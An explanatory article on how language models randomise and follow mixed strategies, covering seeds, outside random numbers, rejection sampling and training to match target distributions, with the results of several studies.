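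The method fails completely for copies of a model when decoding is deterministic. At temperature zero, copies with identical prompts write identical strings, calculate identical totals and make identical choices. The same happens at higher temperatures if every copy's sampler uses the same random seed, because each sampler then makes the same sequence of draws. In the tests by Misaki and Akiba, each call had its own sampler seed.

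In one of their experiments, a model wrote 100 strings at temperature zero, and the strings became more complex as the model reasoned for longer. They conclude that a model can produce complex, high-entropy strings through reasoning alone. But the model wrote the strings in sequence, and every prompt after the first listed the strings it had already written. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning can replace the sampler's randomness when copies of a model all receive the same prompt, because ten copies given the first prompt would all have written the first string.

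The experiment measured complexity partly by how little a compression program could shorten the text. Such a test detects patterns within a text, but not whether someone else would write the same one. The digits of pi hardly compress, yet everyone who calculates them gets the same digits. A string written at temperature zero might surprise an opponent who knows nothing about the model, but an opponent who can run the same model on the same prompt can reproduce it exactly. Copies at temperature zero can make different choices only if their prompts differ.

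## What changes when the random number comes from outside the model?

A model that receives a random number can usually follow a mixed strategy closely, because turning the number into a choice only takes arithmetic. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for one sample from a given distribution, without explaining how to use the number. For a list of options, the models gave each option a segment of the range from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability, then chose the option whose segment contained the number.

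In one example, Qwen3-32B had to move left with probability 20%, right with 40%, up with 30% and down with 10%. It set up these buckets:

- left: 0 to 0.2
- right: 0.2 to 0.6
- up: 0.6 to 0.9
- down: 0.9 to 1

The supplied number was 0.337, so the model answered "right". Over many calls, its choices closely matched all four probabilities. Without a supplied number, models chose "left" too often.

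The same procedure failed for GPT-4o in the sampling-algorithm test by Jang and colleagues because the model had to make up the number itself.

Conversion does require a model of a certain size. The table gives p-values for Qwen3 models, where anything above 0.05 passes.

| Qwen3 model size | Digits 0 to 9, equally likely | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | below 10⁻²³¹ |
| 1.7B | 0.0002 | below 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
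| 4B | 0.23 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 8B | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14B | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32B | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four larger models have the same p-value for digits, probably because they all received the same numbers and converted them without error. (Some of the supplied numbers recur in the published examples for different models.)

The normal distribution is harder because the model has to find the value below which a given share of the bell curve lies. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received 0.0686, for example, it answered −1.486, because about 6.86% of the curve lies below that value.

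Gemini 3 Pro also successfully sampled from a mixture of two bell curves, weighted 40% and 60%, using one random number both to choose a curve and to draw from it. The number, 0.639, fell in the second curve's bucket, which ran from 0.4 to 1. The model calculated that it lay 0.399 of the way along that bucket and used 0.399 as a new random number to draw from the second curve. This works because a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 is also equally likely to fall anywhere within its bucket.

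Newer models also convert numbers into draws accurately. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote two strings, built a number from them, and converted it into a draw from one of five distributions. The researchers measured error before and after the conversion as the largest gap between the actual and expected share of values below any point. The two errors differed by at most 0.02 in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. Most of the error came from the strings, and replacing them with program-generated strings reduced it.

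If each of the ten copies with the crashed server received its own random number from outside the model, it could restart the server if that number was below 0.1. This would work even at temperature zero, where string seeds fail. But anyone who can send each copy a different random number can probably also label the copies 1 to 10 and have only copy 1 restart the server. Random numbers are more useful when the copies get them from separate sources that cannot coordinate, or when an opponent is trying to predict the choice.

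### Code tools and repeated seeds

A model that can run code can get the random number by running a program. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) asked a model that had not played the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors to make its choice in code. The model wrote a program that used Python's standard random-choice function, which gives each move a probability of one-third.

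Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run such programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restarted for every call. The programs were correct, but the results were heavily biased towards certain values.

The likely cause is the seed, because a pseudorandom generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed. Python normally takes an unpredictable seed from the operating system if the program doesn't set one, and the models' programs usually didn't. Gu and colleagues suspect that the sandbox set the same seed on every run.

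A shared seed, like any shared random number, would make the ten copies act alike. With the seed 42, Python's first random number between 0 and 1 is always 0.639, so copies that restart the server only when the number is below 0.1 would never restart it. Someone who read one copy's program would see nothing wrong.

Models sometimes set a fixed seed themselves. In one reply, Qwen3-32B wrote a program for drawing 1,024 digits that set the seed to 42, with a comment that this made the results reproducible. Programmers often do this to repeat an experiment, but here it would give every copy the same list.

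Gu and colleagues then told the models to make their results differ between runs, for example by using the current time as the seed. Gemini 3 Pro followed this instruction well and sampled correctly. The Gemini 2.5 models did not always set the seed this way, and their results were still biased to varying degrees.

Programs that use the time as a seed can also end up with the same seed. Gu and colleagues expect the bias to return when many calls run at almost the same moment, though they did not measure this. The risk is greatest if a program rounds the time to whole seconds, because all copies started within the same second would then share a seed. A Python program can instead use the "secrets" module, which gets random numbers from the operating system and has no seed to set.

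### Running a generator by hand

A model without a code tool can work through a generator's code in its reasoning, if the prompt supplies the code and a seed. The generator that Gu and colleagues used keeps a number called its state, which starts as the seed. Each draw updates the state:

new state = (1,103,515,245 × old state + 12,345) mod 2,147,483,648

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. The last digit of the new state serves as a random digit. Starting from the seed 1000, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated a new state of 1,856,145,921 and answered 1.

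Qwen3-1.7B got the right digit in only 21% of calls, compared with 93% for Qwen3-4B, 98% for Qwen3-8B, and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results were similar for numbers between 0 and 1, where Gu and colleagues counted any answer within 0.01 as correct.

These draws would not have been independent even with perfect arithmetic, because Gu and colleagues gave the calls consecutive seeds. With this generator, adding one to the seed always adds about 0.514 to the first number between 0 and 1, wrapping round to 0 after 1. The resulting numbers are spread more evenly than random numbers, which probably explains why several models had a p-value of 1.00.

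Because of this regularity, ten consecutive seeds produce numbers in two tight clusters, so often several of the ten copies would get a number below 0.1 or none would. Averaged over starting seeds, the chance that exactly one copy acts would be only about 11%, compared with 39% for independent draws.

The method failed for the normal distribution. The supplied code needed two random numbers for each draw, so the models had to update the state twice. The first update multiplies a small seed, but the second multiplies a state that may have ten digits. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied 1,103,515,245 by 444,797,859 and got 490,886,191,097,864,355 instead of 490,841,218,349,860,455. Because the generator keeps only a remainder, an error like this completely changes the next state.

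Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these draws was below 5%, and all six models failed the goodness-of-fit test. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had passed that test for the same distribution when they only had to convert a supplied number, so the long multiplication seems to be the main obstacle.

An agent that randomises often would use a lot of compute if it wrote a program or pages of arithmetic for every draw. Gu and colleagues therefore suggest a sampler that keeps its state between calls, though they have not tested it. Each time the model requested a number, the sampler would return the next one in its sequence and save its place. Copies of a model would need to share one sampler or use separate samplers with unrelated seeds.

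### Accepting and rejecting proposals

Xiao and colleagues tried a method they call verbalized rejection sampling, which leaves more of the random choice to the model. Ordinary rejection sampling draws proposed outcomes from a simple source, then accepts or rejects each one so that the accepted outcomes follow the target distribution. In their version, a program flips a fair coin and tells the model the result, the target distribution and the coin's probabilities. The model replies T to accept or F to reject. After a rejection, the program makes a new proposal in a new call.

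If P(x) is the target probability of outcome x and Q(x) is the probability that the coin proposes it, the model should accept x with probability

A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Suppose the target is 30% ones and 70% zeros. M is then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the model should accept every 0 and three-sevenths of the 1s, or about 43%. Out of 1,000 proposals it would accept about 500 zeros and 214 ones, which gives the required 30%.

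The table shows by how many percentage points four models missed the requested probability of a "1". The figures are averages over 101 targets from 0% to 100% and four wordings, with 100 samples for each.

| Model | Asked for a sample directly | Verbalized rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.8 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.1 | 5.4 |

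A perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points on average because of sampling noise, and a model that always gave the likelier answer would miss by 25.

This method's success is puzzling because accepting 43% of the 1s is itself a random choice of the kind models are bad at. Part of the explanation is that the model must accept one of the two outcomes every time it appears, which requires no randomness, and Llama did this almost without error. Mistakes on the other outcome also shrink in the final result. If the model in the example accepted 53% of the 1s instead of 43%, the final share of 1s would be about 35%, which is off by about five points rather than ten.

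An outside coin would help even a model that cannot control its acceptance rate. If the model always accepted when the required rate was above one half and always rejected when it was below, its average miss would be about 14 points instead of 25, because the coin supplies some of the variation. One of Llama's published replies follows this rule. The target was 75% ones and the proposal was a 0, which Llama should have accepted a third of the time. Llama calculated this correctly, wrote that it had no random number generator, and rejected the 0 because one third is less than one half. The models' actual misses were below 14 points, so their decisions must have varied in a way that brought the results closer to the target than this rule would.

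Xiao and colleagues prove a general bound. Assume that the model makes no error on the outcome it should always accept, and that its acceptance rate for the other is off by at most c. With a fair coin as the source, and L as the target probability of the likelier outcome, their bound becomes

TV ≤ Lc / (1 − Lc)

This is smaller than c, the worst error of a direct sampler with the same bias, whenever c is less than 1/L − 1. The method therefore has a smaller worst-case error for a 30/70 target if c is below 43 percentage points, and for a 10/90 target if c is below 11 points.

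The wording of the prompt might also explain some of the improvement. To test this, Xiao and colleagues always proposed a 1 and measured how closely Llama's acceptance rate matched the required rate. The average miss was 11.7 points, compared with 19.6 for direct requests, so the wording seemed to help Llama, but GPT-4.1 nano's miss rose to 26.4 points.

Llama had often left M out of its calculation. When the prompt told it to include M, its acceptance rate became less accurate, missing the target by 18.3 points, almost as much as with direct requests. With the same instruction, the full method missed by only 7.3 points. This is good evidence that most of the improvement comes from the procedure and its outside coin.

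The procedure would be least helpful for rare actions. Each of the ten copies should act 10% of the time, so it would have to accept one in nine proposals to act. A model that rejected every proposal with a required acceptance rate below one half would never act. The procedure also helped less when there were more possible outcomes. When Llama had to draw the number of heads in a set of coin flips, the procedure reduced its error by 61% for one flip and 33% for five.

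A program that can supply coin flips can usually also supply a number between 0 and 1, which would let a capable model avoid making the random decision itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest their method for settings where a model cannot run code, and do not present it as a replacement for programs that supply random numbers. They compare it to research on whether models can do arithmetic without a calculator.

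### Is it still the model's own strategy?

A strategy can belong to a player who needs help to carry it out. A penalty kicker who decides to shoot left 30% of the time and uses a random-number table to choose each shot is still following their own strategy. Guo and colleagues argue that a model that has to call an outside generator has "merely memorized the vocabulary of probability" and still lacks the underlying skill. They are right that a tool can hide a weakness, which will return when the tool is missing or has a fixed seed, but that weakness doesn't make the strategy any less the model's own.

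Even when a model answers directly, the randomness comes from the sampler, as Jang and colleagues point out. The process is much the same when a model writes "A 30%, B 70%" and a program draws from those probabilities, except that the program draws a whole action instead of a token.

Who chose the probabilities matters more than where the random number came from. Foster separates selecting a mixed strategy from implementing it, and an outside generator helps only with implementation. If the model decides to randomise, sets the weights and acts on the result, the strategy is its own, even though the random number comes from outside. If the user specifies both the probabilities and the random number, the model is carrying out the user's strategy. In verbalized rejection sampling with a 50/50 target, the model should accept every proposal, so the coin alone determines the outcome.

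A model with access to a generator may not use it, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra in Wang's weighted-die test. As with string seeds, the model must also accept the first result. If it aims to choose A 30% of the time but draws again whenever it gets A and keeps the second result, it will choose A only 9% of the time, even with a perfect generator.

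## Can models be trained to sample what they are asked to?

String seeds and outside generators work around the errors in a model's probabilities. Further training could correct those errors, but the usual rewards score each answer separately, so they cannot detect a wrong frequency. If a prompt asks for heads 30% of the time, "heads" and "tails" are both valid answers. Training on example answers has the same problem if each prompt comes with only one answer, because a model that sees this prompt once, followed by "tails", learns to answer "tails".

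### Training on the right probabilities

One solution is to train the model on the whole target distribution. Yiming Zhang, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues did this in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), where they tuned models to spread their answers over the valid options. They minimised the cross-entropy between the target distribution q and the model's distribution π:

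−Σ q(x) ln π(x), summed over all options x

This loss is lowest when π equals q, so a model that always gives the more likely answer has a high loss. For a target of 30% heads, the loss is 0.61 if the model gives heads 30% of the time, 0.69 at 50% and 1.39 at 1%.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each of their 1,988 training prompts asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. They switched reasoning off and trained only a small set of added weights.

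They compared two versions of the training. One uses exact next-token probabilities. As in the earlier example of choosing from 1 to 30, where the first digit should be "1" with probability 11/30, the right probability of a token depends on all the answers that could follow it. If p is the text of the answer so far and v is a possible next token, then

q(v | p) = (target probability of all answers that start with p and then v) / (target probability of all answers that start with p)

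In the other version, a program draws numbers from the target distribution and the model trains on them as ordinary example answers, so no such calculation is needed. Each prompt comes with 32 draws in total, so the examples reflect the right frequencies.

The tests used 12 kinds of distribution absent from the training, including biased coins and a choice among six options with stated probabilities. The error in the table below is the Wasserstein distance (how far the model's numbers would have to move, on average, to match the target) divided by the width of the range that holds the middle 90% of the target. With 1,000 draws, a perfect sampler would score about 0.01 on a normal distribution. The last three columns give accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems.

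| Model | Error before | Error, exact probabilities | Error, sampled answers | Maths before | Maths, exact probabilities | Maths, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.356 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 69% | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.247 | 0.135 | 0.156 | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 | 62% | 2% | 3% |

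(A few absurdly large numbers roughly double GPT-OSS-20B's error before training.)

Across all 12 models, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. The two versions were about equally accurate after the same number of steps, though the one using exact probabilities brought the models' next-token probabilities to the same level of accuracy in about a tenth of the steps. The improvement also held when the prompt was reworded. On half of the test prompts, each tuned model's next-token probabilities were closer to the target under the worst of four wordings than the original model's were under the best.

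Baldelli and colleagues also ran the 2024 method on four of the models. It improved three of them, but the remaining error in their next-token probabilities was 2.7 to 5.7 times as large as with the newer method. On the 2024 method's benchmark, each method did better on two of the four models.

Training also worked better than string seeds here. On six of the 12 new kinds of distribution, a string seed lowered Qwen3 14B's error from 0.246 to 0.164, while training on exact probabilities lowered it to 0.085. Only 60% of the string-seed replies contained a usable number. Most of these targets are continuous distributions, where string seeds had also helped little in Misaki and Akiba's tests.

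Some of the improvement carried over to requests that state no probabilities. When asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3 14B chose Wednesday 80% of the time before training and about 40% afterwards, which is still nearly three times the even share of one in seven. When Gemma 3 27B was asked for a random city, four cities made up 74% of its answers before training and 15% or 24% afterwards, depending on the version.

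### What the training costs

This training can greatly lower a model's mathematics score, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the training examples, which are short answers without reasoning, may shift a model towards shorter replies and so harm tasks that need long ones. The mathematics scores of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B changed by no more than four percentage points, which is within the noise for 100 problems. Average scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense rose slightly.

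Training on exact probabilities also made some models worse at following a format. One task, from the audit by Zhao and colleagues, was to write medical exam questions. After training, GPT-OSS-20B spread its answer positions more evenly, and their total variation distance from an even spread fell from 0.17 to 0.06. But the share of its replies that were complete questions fell from 100% to 21%.

After training on exact probabilities, 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, so the training did not simply flatten their probabilities everywhere. Baldelli and colleagues still recommend an ordinary random number generator for drawing from a distribution that someone has written down, because it is exact and takes less computation. They see the training as useful mainly when the valid answers are hard to list, as when a model is asked to name a random city.

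### Rewarding answers that are too rare

Arabi and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, so the model trains on its own answers. They start from a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each response receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. In mathematics, the reward is usually for a correct answer. Arabi and colleagues replace it with

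reward = 2(q − f)

where q is the target probability of the response's outcome and f is the share of the *other* responses in the group with the same outcome. An answer that the group gives too rarely earns a positive reward, and one that it gives too often earns a negative reward.

Suppose the target is 30% heads, and a group of ten responses contains nine heads and one tail. Each heads response matches eight of the other nine, so f = 8/9. The tails response matches none of the others, so f = 0.

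| Outcome | Responses | q | f | Reward | After subtracting the mean of −0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 9 | 0.3 | 0.889 | −1.18 | −0.26 |
| Tails | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | +1.40 | +2.32 |

Training on this group makes heads less likely and tails more likely, although both are valid answers. If the model later gave tails too often, the effect would reverse.

The reward for each response is based only on the other responses in its group, because counting the response itself would make rare answers look too common. For example, if an option with a target of 5% appears once in a group of ten, counting that response would make the option's frequency f 10% and the reward negative, even though the option appears in none of the other nine responses.

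A short calculation shows why this reward leads towards the target. The other responses are independent draws from the model, so f equals π(x) on average, and the average reward for outcome x is 2(q(x) − π(x)). Outcome x appears with probability π(x), and each appearance changes the model's weights in the direction that most increases ln π(x), by an amount proportional to the reward. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, and using π(x)∇ln π(x) = ∇π(x), the average change is proportional to

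Σ π(x) × 2(q(x) − π(x)) × ∇ln π(x) = −∇ Σ (π(x) − q(x))²

On average, training therefore reduces the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target, which is zero only when they match.

Subtracting the group's mean slightly biases the training towards fewer outcomes. For a target of 30% heads, the training's optimum is 27.5% heads with groups of ten and 29.7% with groups of 64, the size that Arabi and colleagues used. With groups of two, the frequencies cancel out completely and the training would lead the model to always give the more likely answer.

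### Why simpler rewards fail

The model learns nothing if every response in a group receives the same reward, based on how well the whole group matches the target. In the example above, the group's TV from the target is 0.6, so each of the ten responses would receive a reward of −0.6. The mean is also −0.6, and subtracting it leaves zero for every response.

Arabi and colleagues tried to repair this by comparing four groups of 64 responses to the same prompt. Responses received a higher reward if their group matched the target more closely, but heads and tails in the same group still received the same reward. On most of the training targets, the median TV started and ended at 0.55. The repaired score still helped on new kinds of distribution, where it removed 25% to 31% of the excess TV. The 2(q − f) reward removed 34% to 39% in matching runs, though the margins of error overlapped.

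Another simplification keeps only the sign of q − f, giving +1 to answers that are too rare and −1 to answers that are too common. This worked about as well as the full reward except on distributions with many rare outcomes, where the median TV ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10.

The sign fails there because a small group cannot measure a small frequency. In a group of 64, f is either zero or at least 1/63, about 1.6%. If an option has a target of 0.1%, its reward is +1 when none of the other 63 responses chose it and −1 otherwise. The average reward is therefore

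2(1 − π)⁶³ − 1

This does not depend on the target, and it stays positive until π reaches about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% target. A thousand copies that should each act 0.1% of the time would then produce about eleven actions on average instead of one. The full reward avoids this overshoot because a rare option gets a tiny positive reward when it is absent from the other responses and a larger negative one when it is present.

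### How much does a small model learn?

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families of distributions. Training took about one hour on a single GPU. The table compares the result with supervised training on the same targets using cross-entropy loss. The sampling columns give median excess TV, and the first two leave out the family with many rare outcomes. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

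| Model | Training targets | New parameters | New families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| 2(q − f) reward | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The model learned much of the skill from the reward on the kinds of distribution it was trained on, but only some of it on new ones. Excess TV on the new families fell by 36%, but the gains were uneven. It fell from 0.606 to 0.139 on one family and stayed at about 0.62 on another. The trained model still did better than the untrained model, which scored 0.478 with the best temperature for each target.

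Supervised training was more accurate on familiar distributions but did much more damage to the model's other abilities. This doesn't show that supervised training always does this much damage. Arabi and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for it, didn't penalize it for moving away from the original model, and didn't tune it to preserve other abilities. Baldelli and colleagues left the original weights unchanged in their experiments, which did little harm to several models.

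The coin results are the most relevant to mixed strategies. The median excess TV on the training coins fell from 0.361 to 0.034. An error of that size would make little difference in the example of the ten copies and the crashed server. If each copy acted 13.4% of the time instead of 10%, exactly one would act in about 37% of cases, compared with the best possible 38.7%.

Rare actions remain difficult. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, a large improvement but still about eight times the target. At that rate, about eight of 200 copies would act on average, instead of the intended one. The bias from subtracting the group mean cannot explain this error, because for this coin it would push the probability of heads towards zero.

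### Control or just variety?

A model can score better on average without following the request more closely, so Arabi and colleagues also tested what the model had learned. They trained one copy on a single target, the series of trials with a 0.551 success probability described earlier. Its median excess TV on the new families fell to 0.397, about as low as after training on 15 families. But when the prompt gave a success probability of 0.155, its excess TV was 0.44, because it had not learned to use the stated number. A model trained on 16 different success probabilities had an excess TV between 0.02 and 0.11 on probabilities it had not seen.

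Rewarding variety by itself made sampling worse. A bonus for unpredictable answers raised the median excess total variation distance on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663. A model needs practice with different requested probabilities to learn to control its sampling.

In a separate experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the small model on choices among at most six options. Some prompts described draws from an urn of coloured balls, and others gave the distribution of a country's answers to a survey question. The tests included new prompts of both kinds and a task not used in training, about the book preferences of different groups. In the last test, they removed the probabilities from the urn and survey prompts, so the model had to work them out from the balls in the urn or its knowledge of the country. The figures are median excess TV.

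| Test | Small model before training | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn draws | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Survey answers | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Urns and surveys without stated probabilities | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

After training, the small model did better than an untrained model about five times its size on every test. Training also lowered its MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points.

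The last row is encouraging because the training prompts always stated the probabilities, yet training also helped when the model had to supply them itself. The row combines urn questions, which need only counting and division, with survey questions, which need knowledge of public opinion, so it doesn't show which of the two improved more. Neither task requires the model to recognise that it should randomise, or to solve a game.

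### Would it work for larger models?

Arabi and colleagues found no benefit from size alone. Four untrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had median excess TVs between 0.63 and 0.72 on the new families, slightly worse than the 1.5B model's 0.59. Size does seem to help after the right training. When Baldelli and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on exact probabilities, the error after training fell steadily with model size, from 0.237 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.097 at 14 billion.

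The largest model in either set of experiments has 27 billion parameters, and none of the models reasoned before answering during training, whereas the strongest current models usually do. The 2(q − f) reward could also apply to models that reason first, since it depends only on the option a response ends in, and the calculation behind it covers responses of any length. But Arabi and colleagues limited most training responses to 24 tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B's loss of mathematical ability suggests that a developer would have to check carefully how the training affects a model's reasoning.

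Both methods also require the trainer to know the target distribution, even if the prompt doesn't state it. For rock-paper-scissors or the ten copies, the trainer could calculate it and let the model work it out from the description. Some models already find the right probabilities in their reasoning but then always choose the more likely option, and this would train them to sample according to those probabilities.
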